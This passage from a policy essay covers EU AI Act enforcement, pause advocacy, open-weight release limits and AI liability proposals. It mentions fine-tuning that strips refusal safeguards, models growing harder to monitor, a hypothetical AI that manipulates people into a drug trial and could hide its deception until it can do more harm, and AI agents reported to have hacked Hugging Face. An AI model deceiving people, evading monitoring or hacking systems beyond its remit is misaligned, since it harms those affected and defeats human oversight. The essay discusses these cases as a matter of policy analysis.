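Open-source models are exempt from part of the first tier. Under Article 53(2) of the Act, a provider can skip the technical documentation and the information for other businesses if it publishes the model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence that lets people use, modify and share the model. The provider still needs a copyright policy and a training-data summary. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so a company cannot avoid the second tier by publishing its weights.

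The second tier does not ban open-weight release outright. The Code gives initially withholding the weights as one example of a safety measure. It also exempts a company from its security measures if the company's model is less capable than one anyone can already download. Each stronger open-weight model therefore reduces the number of closed models that companies must protect from theft.

### What the Code of Practice asks

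The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers, while its third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, according to AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A company that refuses to sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance in another way. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic committed to signing in July 2025, and Meta refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*.

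Like the American state laws, the safety chapter is built around a safety framework. A signatory must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models. In the framework, the company must state when it will run quick tests during a model's development. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far. Such forecasts would help a government prepare a halt before one was urgently needed.

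Before releasing a model, the company must report to the AI Office on how the model works, its expected uses and its risks. After release, it must normally give independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can usually delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days. These evaluation rules answer some of the complaints about disclosure laws that let developers choose all their own tests, though the company still sets the criteria for choosing the evaluators.

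CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as a minimum standard that goes "far beyond current industry practices". It expects the chapter to improve safety if enough companies adopt the Code. Companies also help shape how the Code works in practice. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model developers see EU launch task force* that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others have joined a group led by the AI Office that coordinates guidance for signatories.

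### The company decides whether to go ahead

The safety chapter contains a rule that looks much like a conditional pause. In the text published by Future of Life Institute, it works as follows:

1. For each risk, the company defines measurable levels based on what a model can do. At least one level must be higher than the model has reached.
2. The company explains how it will use these levels to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why this approach is good enough.
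3. It tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
4. It compares the results with its criteria. It must leave a safety margin in case the tests underestimated the model, the model improves later or the safeguards fail.
5. If the risks are acceptable, the company may proceed. If they are not, or soon will not be, it must first take measures such as withholding or withdrawing the model and adding safeguards, and then assess the risks again.
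6. It justifies its decision in the report to the AI Office, and describes the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

Read literally, the rule applies to development as well as release, so a company that found an unacceptable risk halfway through training would have to deal with it before continuing. But the chapter requires a full assessment only before release and after certain later changes, and allows lighter tests during training. It lists restrictions on release, new safeguards and another assessment as remedies, but does not specifically require a company to stop a training run. The rule is therefore much more likely to delay a product than the research behind it.

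The bigger difference from the conditional pause proposed in 2023 is that, under the Code, the company rather than a regulator sets the limit, interprets the tests and decides when its new safeguards are good enough to resume. The company must state in its framework whether governments or other outsiders influence these decisions, but it can comply by stating that they do not. Competitors can carry on when one company stops.

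The AI Office can still argue that a company's criteria are too lax, because the Code requires "appropriate" levels and state-of-the-art methods. But the rule sets no maximum acceptable risk. If a company accepted a 1% chance of catastrophe, officials would have to show that this was inappropriate without an official limit to cite. The Code is also voluntary. Meta, for example, must assess and reduce systemic risks under the Act, but has not promised to follow the Code's procedure for deciding whether to proceed.

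Huijts, a competition lawyer, argues that the Act generally does not cover internal research models or tests before release. An incident in a company's test environment might therefore break no EU rule. This gap is serious for anyone worried about AI systems that speed up AI research, since a company could use such a system privately for months before selling it. California's SB 53 at least gives the state some information about internal models.

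European politicians disagree about whether the Act needs to change. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has repeatedly said the Act is adequate for the risks from autonomous AI agents. Scientific advisers want more oversight of models that companies develop for internal use in Europe. Several MEPs say that recent incidents have exposed gaps in the law.

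### What the Commission has done with its powers

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. In May 2026, it still depended on companies to volunteer access to their models. OpenAI offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. Anthropic had held four or five meetings with the Commission about its Mythos model without agreeing to give access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no such law to enforce, had already tested Mythos.

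Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models even before release and restrict access to them. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, while California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation.

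The AI Office was due to gain 38 more staff to monitor companies, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). It also has a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had asked for. They had backed a proposal for 100 people in the AI safety unit alone, and complained that nobody at the office had the job of following the latest developments in AI.

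The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The Commission did not name the recipients, but it reportedly questioned OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, even though Meta had refused to sign the Code.

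By late November, the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their safety incidents. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The answers could contain more alarming evidence than California's incident reports, because the Commission is asking about specific events and can fine companies that mislead it.

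Enforcement had not visibly gone beyond asking questions. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three policy organisations, two MEPs and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also asked the EU to develop ways to check companies' claims about their computing power and test results. None of the three organisations is a pause group. The MEP Axel Voss has separately criticised the Commission's enforcement and said companies are not doing enough to avoid losing control of their models.

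Four months is too short to conclude that the Commission will never restrict a model, but it has reasons to hesitate. The EU wants to catch up with the United States and China in AI, and its recent fines on American technology companies have irritated President Trump. Even if the Commission did restrict a model, the company could lose its European customers and keep training in California. The threat of lost sales could make frontier development less profitable, but the Act gives the Commission no power to stop it worldwide.

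European legislators can also retreat, as they have on other parts of the Act. Amendments adopted in 2026 postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, until December 2027, and the rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products until August 2028. In the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*, Arba Kokalari, one of the MEPs in charge of the amendments, calls for "stop-the-clock, simplified rules". The amendments did not delay enforcement of the general-purpose rules, so people mainly concerned with frontier AI lost little. But they show that legislators can relax a duty after it becomes law.

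### Pause groups in Brussels

The demand for a pause was part of the debate that produced the general-purpose rules. In April 2023, MEPs working on the Act called for additional rules for powerful general-purpose AI. They shared some of the concerns in FLI's letter asking for a six-month pause, but found parts of the letter too alarmist. They also cited the rapid progress of AI and the public's new access to it, so the letter was at most one of several influences.

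PauseAI organised a protest at Microsoft in Brussels the following month to demand a summit on pausing AI. It returned in February 2026 with a larger, three-day gathering of about eighty people from fifteen countries. On the last day, 23 February, it held a conference inside the European Parliament with the Czech MEP Ondřej Kolář. Eight MEPs attended, according to da Rui and Fournes. PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence* reports that about 100 people then demonstrated outside.

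The demonstrators wanted the EU to go beyond enforcing the AI Act and open negotiations on a global treaty to pause frontier development until safety research had made demonstrable progress. They also wanted monitoring of computing power, compulsory safety evaluations and enforceable limits before companies built larger systems. They did not ask the EU to repeal the Act. In its announcement, PauseAI says that the EU has "shown leadership with the AI Act" and "must go further", which approves of the Act as a first step but does not endorse each of its rules.

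Fournes, who runs PauseAI, told MEPs that the Act was an important law but "was not designed to address the existential risk" from a race to superintelligence. He argued that the EU could start building a treaty without waiting for the United States, as countries had done with the Paris climate agreement. He also said that ASML and the German company Zeiss, which makes the optics for ASML's machines, gave Europe leverage. Unlike the AI Act, control over their equipment could restrict AI training anywhere in the world.

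The EU has since moved a little closer to the first demand. After the American midterm elections in November 2026, it renewed its push for a global agreement on AI, and Virkkunen said it was pursuing one through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. However, the EU wants international safety rules, and Uuk's summary of the plans does not mention a pause.

Da Rui and Fournes of PauseAI write that the conference led Brando Benifei, one of the AI Act's lead negotiators, to suggest extending the Code of Practice towards conditional restrictions on development above certain capability thresholds. PauseAI is the only known source for this suggestion. Its report from the time quotes Benifei as saying "We need to deal with the risk" of losing control, but does not mention the Code.

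Benifei's views had changed since the Act was being negotiated. *EU's new A.I. regulation looks past 'existential risks'* (Vanham and Gordon, 2023) quotes him as saying that reality was about "what happens today, not apocalyptic scenarios". In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (Benifei, 2025), he and other negotiators of the Act asked Virkkunen to reject any Code that failed to protect people from systemic risks. Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice* reports that he and a fellow MEP welcomed the Code, when it appeared, as a compromise and a "first level of protection".

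Benifei was already asking for stronger rules before PauseAI's conference. Digital Watch's *How the EU’s GPAI Code Shapes Safe and Trustworthy AI Governance* (2026) records a discussion at the AI summit in India three days earlier. He said there that the Code was meant to create "a culture of restraint", but that "we need to go even further" on military AI and loss of control. He thought governments rather than companies had to take the lead. He did not call for conditional restrictions on development, so the conference may have prompted that idea. In October, he discussed the case for new liability rules with Jahangir, which suggests he was also looking for solutions outside the Code.

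If the Commission took up the suggestion, it could build on the Code, which already commits companies to defining levels of capability and proceeding only if the risk is acceptable. A revised version could set the same levels for every signatory and require companies to get the AI Office's agreement before training a model beyond them. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter have asked for regular reviews, perhaps every two years, and the change could be made at one of these.

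However, companies could refuse to sign the stricter version and comply with the Act another way. They could also argue that the Code is supposed to explain the Act's existing duties and cannot add a power to forbid training. To bind every company, supporters would probably have to persuade the EU's legislators to amend the Act, and the European Parliament has just voted to postpone some of the Act's other rules.

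## Limits on releasing model weights

The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a dangerous model from the EU market, but people who have already downloaded the weights can keep running it. A later halt would not remove those copies either, which is why some pause advocates consider publishing frontier weights more serious than selling access to the same model.

### Why nobody can undo a release

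A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can monitor how customers use the model, block abusers, fix faults or shut the model down. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this with copies that others have downloaded. MIRI (2024) made this argument to the US Commerce Department and concluded that developers should publish weights only if they can be confident that no significant harm will follow. MIRI thought the models available then were probably too weak to cause a catastrophe, and mainly wanted to set a precedent for stronger ones.

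Built-in safeguards offer little protection, because whoever holds the weights can remove them. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but a user can reverse this with a little fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) add in *Beyond the Binary* that well-meaning users can weaken the safeguards by accident and that standard tests often miss the change. They report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face, a central site for sharing models, hosts thousands of versions with their safeguards deliberately removed.

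A model can also become more capable after its release. MIRI points out that new prompting methods, supporting software and fine-tuning can bring out abilities that the developer's tests missed. A company that hosts the model can respond by restricting it, but if the company has published the weights, it is too late to do anything.

No one can switch off a model once its weights are published. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a 2026 bill that would require large AI companies to be able to shut down a model or cut off its customers in a crisis. The requirement would apply only to copies that a company hosts. California's SB 1047 had a similar gap.

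The more dangerous the published models are when a halt begins, the more this weakens it. MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep using existing AI, so ordinary open models are compatible with it. But Scher and colleagues would require no approval for training runs below 10^22 FLOP, and fine-tuning takes a fraction of the computation used in the original training. If inspectors counted only the new computation, someone could make a published model considerably more dangerous without crossing the threshold.

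### The protest at Meta

On 29 September 2023, Holly Elmore led a protest outside Meta's San Francisco office. According to insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023), the protesters demanded that Meta stop publishing its models' weights, a practice they called "irreversible proliferation". Elmore singled out Meta because, unlike other leading companies, it planned to keep publishing weights.

Some people who shared her concern about AI disliked the message. They said Meta's existing models were not dangerous and the protest should target its policy of publishing whatever it built next. Others pointed out that Meta also released "base" models, which have no safety training to remove.

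About 25 people came. It was the first protest Elmore had organised, and she told The Inside View that the press showed far more interest than she expected. Many journalists already had complaints about Meta, and a dispute with one company was easier to explain than a demand on governments. But before the protest, Elmore had written that even knowledgeable people needed a lot of background to see why publishing weights mattered, and that she would probably focus her next several events on a pause.

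### What the groups say now

MIRI has the clearest position of the four main groups, though its statement dates from March 2024. Its later draft treaty mainly controls chips, training and research into algorithms.

PauseAI's October 2024 proposal does not specifically mention publishing weights. It requires approval for deployment, which would strictly limit open weights if publication counts as deployment, but PauseAI does not say whether it does.

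Neither PauseAI US nor ControlAI has a known current position on open weights. Elmore was still setting up PauseAI US when she discussed the Meta protest in her interview, so the protest reflects her views in 2023 rather than the organisation's current position. ControlAI's draft licence for training would apply before there were any weights to publish, which may make a separate rule less urgent.

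This near-silence is typical of AI safety organisations, most of which have stayed quietly neutral, according to Scott Alexander's *Open Questions On Open Weights* in Astral Codex Ten. A few have proposed policies that would end open-weight AI, but he says they treat this as collateral damage rather than a goal.

### Publishing algorithms

PauseAI also suggests considering, in the long term, limits on publishing training algorithms and methods for running models more efficiently. Unlike weights, which are a finished model, a training algorithm is useful only to someone with enough chips and data to train one. PauseAI expects training to become so cheap that a potentially superintelligent model might cost a few thousand dollars. Governments could then no longer prevent dangerous training by tracking chips, and a newly published algorithm could suddenly put such training within many people's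 reach.

PauseAI gives the Transformer, the design behind nearly all recent language models, as an example of a publication that made such a jump possible. It suggests enforcing a ban the way governments ban other kinds of information, such as illegal pornography. A ban on algorithms would be harder to enforce, because an official would have to judge whether a mathematics paper might make training much cheaper, while a moderator can usually recognise an illegal image. A researcher can also remember an algorithm and explain it to a colleague, which nobody can do with billions of weights.

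Scher and colleagues would go further and restrict some of the research itself, using interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance. Either policy would affect companies that never publish weights, while a limit on weights would still let researchers publish their methods.

### From testing to a ban

Governments could limit the publication of weights in several ways, which are listed here from mildest to strictest:

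| Rule | When a developer may publish weights |
|---|---|
| Testing before release | After the model passes safety tests |
| Tiered release | On conditions that become stricter as models become more capable |
| Capability ceiling | Only if the model is below a set level |
| Ban | Never |

Testing has the widest support. Anthropic wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks in all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) criticizes the Trump administration's voluntary review for apparently leaving out open models. He would forbid the release of any model that failed.

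A common objection is that testing an open model is pointless because users can remove its safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy replies that people can bypass the safeguards on closed models too. A better answer is to test the model after modifying it as an attacker would. OpenAI did this before releasing its gpt-oss models in 2025, by fine-tuning versions of them to perform malicious tasks. It concluded that these versions were not substantially more dangerous than models already available.

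Özcan and colleagues object that this standard shifts with each new release. Each company can compare its model with the latest one, so a series of small increases in risk could add up to a large one without any company making an obviously reckless decision. OpenAI also judged its own tests. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations.

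Their alternative is tiered release, in which evaluators would assess a model's risks at a given level of capability and decide whether its developer could publish it safely under current conditions or what extra safeguards it would need. More advanced models would face stricter conditions. In high-stakes fields, developers might eventually share some weights only with verified users for approved purposes, much as hospitals restrict access to medical databases.

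The tiers would allow for large differences between open models. Among the ten most downloaded text generators on Hugging Face in July 2025, some were about 400 times larger than others, and Özcan and colleagues think one rule for all of them would make little sense. But even under the most restrictive tier, one verified user could leak the weights and make them available to anyone. This happened to Meta's first LLaMA model, which the company had offered only to researchers.

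A capability ceiling would be simpler. Legislators could set it at the point where a model poses a particular danger, such as giving meaningful help with making a biological weapon, or a certain distance behind the best closed models. A ceiling tied to the best closed models would rise as they improved, so it would only delay the release of dangerous models. A ceiling based on computing power would have to fall over time. MIRI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train an equally capable model halves about every eight months. At that rate, a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP would have to drop to about 1.25 × 10^25 within two years to keep out equally capable models.

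MIRI's standard could in practice limit how capable a model can be if its weights are to be released. It would allow developers to publish weights when they are confident that doing so won't cause significant harm, but MIRI also says that nobody can reliably rule out dangerous capabilities, even after training. The standard would be harder to meet for more capable models.

A complete ban would also cover small models that pose no serious danger. MacCarthy calls it "a terrible idea", and Anthropic says it has never advocated one.

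### The case for open weights

In July 2026, technology companies published a letter urging the US government not to restrict open models prematurely. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) attributes the letter to the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open model that came close to American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies accused of copying American models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatory companies by early August. More than 270 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI, had signed by the time Microsoft closed the list.

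Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices. It says open weights also let customers keep their data on their own machines and avoid depending on one supplier, while competition lowers prices and prevents a few companies from controlling an essential technology. The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they say defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that outsiders can find flaws in an open model that a company working alone might miss.

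The research argument is strong for today's models, and MIRI accepts it. For more dangerous models, MIRI suggests that governments help researchers study the models' internal workings without receiving a copy of the weights. That would meet many of safety researchers' needs, but it would not help a start-up that wants to run its own model.

The defence argument depends on the kind of attack. In Anthropic's reply to the letter, published three days later, Dario Amodei doubts that wide access will necessarily help defenders more than attackers. He worries that a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence could take years. He agrees with the signatories about access and competition, and wants safety to be determined by tests.

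Many of the letter's signatories would profit from cheap open models. Shepard (2026) notes that Nvidia could sell more chips if more businesses ran such models. Mowshowitz mocks Microsoft and Nvidia for praising openness while keeping their own main products closed. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has the opposite interest.

Pause groups may also hesitate because limiting open weights could speed up frontier development. Cheap open models take customers from the closed companies and may leave them with less money for larger training runs. Open models also help safety researchers and show the public what AI can do. But they give more developers a strong starting point and may push the leading companies to move faster. It is unclear which effect is larger.

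### A side without a leader

Alexander writes that nobody admits to leading the opposition to open weights. Some Trump officials dislike Chinese models but have not explicitly asked for a full ban. Anthropic supports open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities". Alexander finds this position ambiguous because the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

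He is neutral himself, but doubts that open-weight AI can last. He thinks governments resist preparing for disasters but act strongly after the first small one. He expects that criminals will use open models for costly hacks, or an AI-assisted attacker will kill a few people with anthrax, and that governments will then ban open weights without any help from safety advocates. If advocates demand a ban now, he argues, they will lose to a large and determined coalition and use up political capital they need for superintelligence, which, unlike hackers, might give no warning.

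Alexander admits that AI could improve so fast that no small biological attack comes before a catastrophic one. Even if a small attack came first, a ban passed after it would stop only new releases, and the model used in the attack would still be on thousands of computers. His plan to wait is safe only if the models published by then can do limited damage, even after users have spent years improving them.

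### What one country could achieve

If the United States limited the release of weights, people could still download foreign models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes Chinese laboratories as the global default for open-weight AI. An American limit would therefore hardly lower the capability of the best open model in the world, unless an American company was about to release a stronger model than its Chinese rivals had, and then only until they caught up.

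Open models might not take long to catch up with closed ones. In 2024, MIRI put the gap at roughly two years, and an estimate cited by Özcan and colleagues put it at between 5 and 22 months, depending on the task. Alexander now puts it at about six months and says it has been that size for several years, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier figures. All of these estimates still suggest that open models eventually match what closed companies can do today. If the United States halted frontier training and China did not, Americans could soon download models stronger than any their own companies were allowed to build.

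A limit could still make dangerous models harder to get. MacCarthy points out that most users rely on sites such as Hugging Face or on cloud services run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. A ban on a particular model would push it into unofficial channels, where fewer people would find it. That might stop a careless amateur, but a foreign government or a skilled criminal group could use a copy hosted abroad. Amodei similarly argues that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do little to stop terrorists, who are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses.

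Amodei would rather act before Chinese models are published. He argues that China cannot build models more powerful than America's without American chips, so stricter export controls would also limit what Chinese companies can publish. He also wants to stop large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. But these measures could make China less willing to cooperate on safety tests, which he says must be global to work.

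The US government has so far avoided restrictions. In November 2026, it was considering making companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Such a rule would discourage some businesses from using Chinese models but would not affect the models' publication.

In October 2026, China proposed export controls on the technology behind its most advanced models, as Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. Developers might need permission to send model weights abroad, though foreigners could still use certain models through websites and apps. The technical thresholds include 10^26 FLOP of training, two trillion parameters and a global top-ten ranking on relevant leaderboards. The draft was open for comment until 15 November.

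Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is showing that it could cut off the supply of open models, not cutting it off. If China did cut it off, an American limit would achieve much more, because people could no longer download an equally strong new Chinese model. The two governments would not need to share the pause groups' fears. If China acted to protect its technology and the United States acted to prevent cyberattacks, their strongest new models would still stay on servers that someone could switch off.

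## Liability and licensing

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can switch it off but has little reason to while customers are paying. Liability would give the company a financial reason to be careful, and licensing would let an official decide whether it may proceed. Either policy can slow frontier development without forbidding it outright.

### What a victim has to prove

American tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, already covers some harm from AI. The usual claim is negligence, which requires the victim to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, doubts that such claims would often succeed against a frontier developer. When a driver hits a pedestrian, he explains in *Your AI Breaks It?*, the court considers whether the driver was speeding, texting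 or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk.

Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way. A developer that had run the usual tests and trained its model to refuse dangerous requests would probably win, even if its engineers knew that people could get round the safeguards. *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil's summary of his longer law article, adds that courts do not count declining to build a system as a reasonable precaution. Declining to build is the precaution pause groups most want developers to take.

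Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, and courts already apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. The activity must be uncommon and carry a high risk even when everyone takes care. Weil thinks courts could treat training and deploying unpredictable AI systems as abnormally dangerous, or state legislatures could instruct them to. Using AI is now very common, so his argument is stronger for training frontier models, which only a few companies do.

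Strict liability also makes a company consider whether releasing a model is worth the risk, because the company has to pay for accidents even if it took the care courts expect. Under negligence, taking that care would protect it from liability.

In either kind of case, the victim normally receives compensatory damages, which cover the loss. Courts can add punitive damages if the defendant acted maliciously or recklessly. One reason to add them is that compensation alone is too weak a deterrent when a defendant has harmed many people who will never win a case.

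### When the harm is larger than the company

Suppose a new model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, which is an expected loss of $10 billion. The company that builds it is worth $100 billion and has no insurance. Under strict liability it would owe the full $1 trillion if the harm occurred, but it could lose only the $100 billion it has. It therefore expects to pay $1 billion, a tenth of the expected harm.

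This distorts the company's decisions. If it expects to earn $3 billion from the model, it will go ahead, although the expected harm to other people is more than three times as large. It will also refuse to spend $2 billion on a safeguard that would remove the danger, because the safeguard would save it only $1 billion. And it gains nothing by reducing the possible harm from $1 trillion to $200 billion, since either would bankrupt it.

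A richer company would bear more of the risk. But even Anthropic, reportedly valued at nearly $1 trillion, might not be able to cover the whole loss, because its value would fall far below that if it caused a catastrophe. Victims could also sue other businesses involved, though Weil estimates that this would raise the most they could recover less than tenfold.

Nobody can be compensated for human extinction, because no victims, courts or companies would remain. A company whose model had a 10% chance of killing everyone would therefore expect to pay no more for that outcome than a company whose model had no chance of it. Its owners and staff have a personal reason to be careful, since they would die too, but liability doesn't add to it. To deter a company from risking extinction, the law has to make it pay beforehand, such as through damages for a smaller accident or an insurance premium.

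Even a company that paid for all the harm it caused might not stop development. If the company in the example expected to earn $15 billion, it would build the model despite an expected liability of $10 billion. Weil considers this the right result, because he wants liability to slow AI only when the risks approach the benefits. A pause group that considers a 1% chance of catastrophe unacceptable, however large the benefits, would disagree.

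### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil wants courts to punish companies for catastrophes that nearly happened. He imagines an AI system that cannot honestly recruit enough volunteers for a drug trial, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer severe side effects. The developer can afford to compensate those patients. But the case also shows that the developer released a system that would deceive people, and a system better at deception might have waited until it could do much more harm. Weil would have the court add punitive damages for that larger risk.

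In the example above, the company escapes paying for $9 billion of the $10 billion in expected harm. The punitive damages needed to make up the difference depend on how many near misses occur for every catastrophe:

| Near misses per catastrophe | Expected near misses, given a 1% chance of catastrophe | Punitive damages needed in each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | $900 million |
| 10 | 0.1 | $90 billion |
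| 1 | 0.01 | $900 billion |

The company could pay the first amount and barely pay the second, but the third is nine times the company's value. Weil makes the same point in general terms. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can address harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable sum, but if there are only ten, the damages are unlikely to make developers guard against the most extreme risks.

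If a court valued each human life at only $1 million, the damages for the extinction of eight billion people would come to $8 quadrillion, or 80,000 times the value of the company. Punitive damages could cover that risk only if about 80,000 near misses occurred for every extinction.

Weil accepted this limitation when a reader worried that a company might take control of the future before any court could act. He replied that his framework "wouldn't work very well" if decision-makers expected warning shots to be rare. Elmore of PauseAI US expects no useful warning at all. People who share her view should therefore expect little from Weil's proposal, though there is good reason to support it for anyone who expects many small accidents first.

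Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the larger risk. For instance, a developer could train its model never to deceive patients in drug trials without changing its general tendency to deceive. Weil would therefore award large punitive damages only where the cheapest way to prevent the small accident would also have reduced the larger risk.

To adopt the proposal, courts would have to drop the requirement of malice or recklessness. They would also have to award damages for harm that never occurred, and Weil knows of no precedent for that. Setting the damages would require an estimate of the catastrophe's size and probability. Karnofsky put the risk from misaligned AI anywhere between 10% and 90%, which suggests that expert witnesses might disagree widely. Weil thinks a legislature is more likely than a court to make these changes. A legislature could also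 announce them in advance, whereas judges have to wait for a case, and AI might progress too fast for one to reach them in time.

Liability would not cover some risks. A company that publishes an advanced model may push its rivals to release theirs carelessly, but a person harmed by a rival's model could not plausibly sue the first company. A developer might move to a country with weaker laws, and a government that builds its own AI can usually claim immunity from lawsuits.

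### Insurance as a private licence

Weil also proposes compulsory insurance. A developer would need liability cover before training or deploying an advanced system, and the required amount would rise with the system's dangerous capabilities. An insurer that doubted the developer's safety plans could charge more or refuse cover. This would help even if the developer's managers thought AI was harmless, because they would still have to persuade the insurer. In February 2026, Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk in which Weil still combined strict liability, insurance and punitive damages.

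If the law required the company in the example to insure the full $1 trillion, a fair premium would be at least $10 billion, so the company would face the cost of the whole risk before it began training. But probably no group of insurers could pay $1 trillion either. If so, an insurer would also ignore any loss beyond what it could pay, and would charge too little. If insurers refused to sell the policy, the company could not train the model, and the law would in effect impose a halt. A legislature could avoid this by requiring only $100 billion of cover, but then other people would again bear nine-tenths of the risk.

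Capping what the developer owes is one way to make insurers more willing to provide cover, and the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 does this for American nuclear power plants. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours strict but limited liability for a narrow set of catastrophic AI accidents. Weil rejects the nuclear model because a cap helps victims get paid but doesn't give the company a reason to prevent the worst accidents.

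Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue that tort law should mostly be a "gap-filler" until governments regulate AI properly. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, but he is prepared to consider licensing for the danger that pause groups fear most. He writes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that if warning shots turn out to be unlikely, governments may need to approve AI models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

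### Liability bills and shields

Several liability proposals in Congress keep some version of the negligence test. Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers for harm, including emotional distress, caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objects that such bills would make companies spend time and money on "bubble-wrapping their tools" before release, though people who want slower development would consider that an advantage.

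Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy announced a narrower bill in October 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face that summer. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards on an agent that they knew, or had reason to know, could hack. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, federal and state attorneys general could also ask a court to block companies that commit or attempt hacking offences. Managers may fear prison more than a fine the company would pay, so the criminal penalties could deter them even if the company could not cover the damage.

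Republican senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026, the Trump America AI Act, would go further. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) reports that it would allow claims for strict liability as well as for negligence or breach of warranty. If a design was "manifestly unreasonable", the victim would not have to show that a better design existed. That could help victims where nobody knows how to build a safer system.

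Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* explains that a developer would be liable when its AI system caused harm through conduct that would be unlawful for a person. A court would start with what the system did, rather than with the tests its developer had run. Breaking into Hugging Face's computers would be illegal for a person, so a similar attack by an AI agent would seem to qualify.

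PauseAI's proposal to make developers liable for crimes that people commit with their models overlaps with these bills. It would also make a developer liable when a fraudster deliberately uses its chatbot, and PauseAI does not say whether good safeguards would be a defence. The Future of Life Institute asked for strict liability in 2023 and supported liability again in 2024. Both groups took these positions before the bills were introduced in Congress, so the documents show what kind of law the groups want but not which bill they back.

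States can act without Congress because tort law is mostly state law. California's SB 1047 would have made developers liable for catastrophic harm, but SB 53 does not include this liability. Trahan's draft would preserve state law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a bill that would combine a federal duty of care with an override of state AI laws. Depending on how the bill defines a state AI law, the override could remove claims that victims might otherwise bring in state courts.

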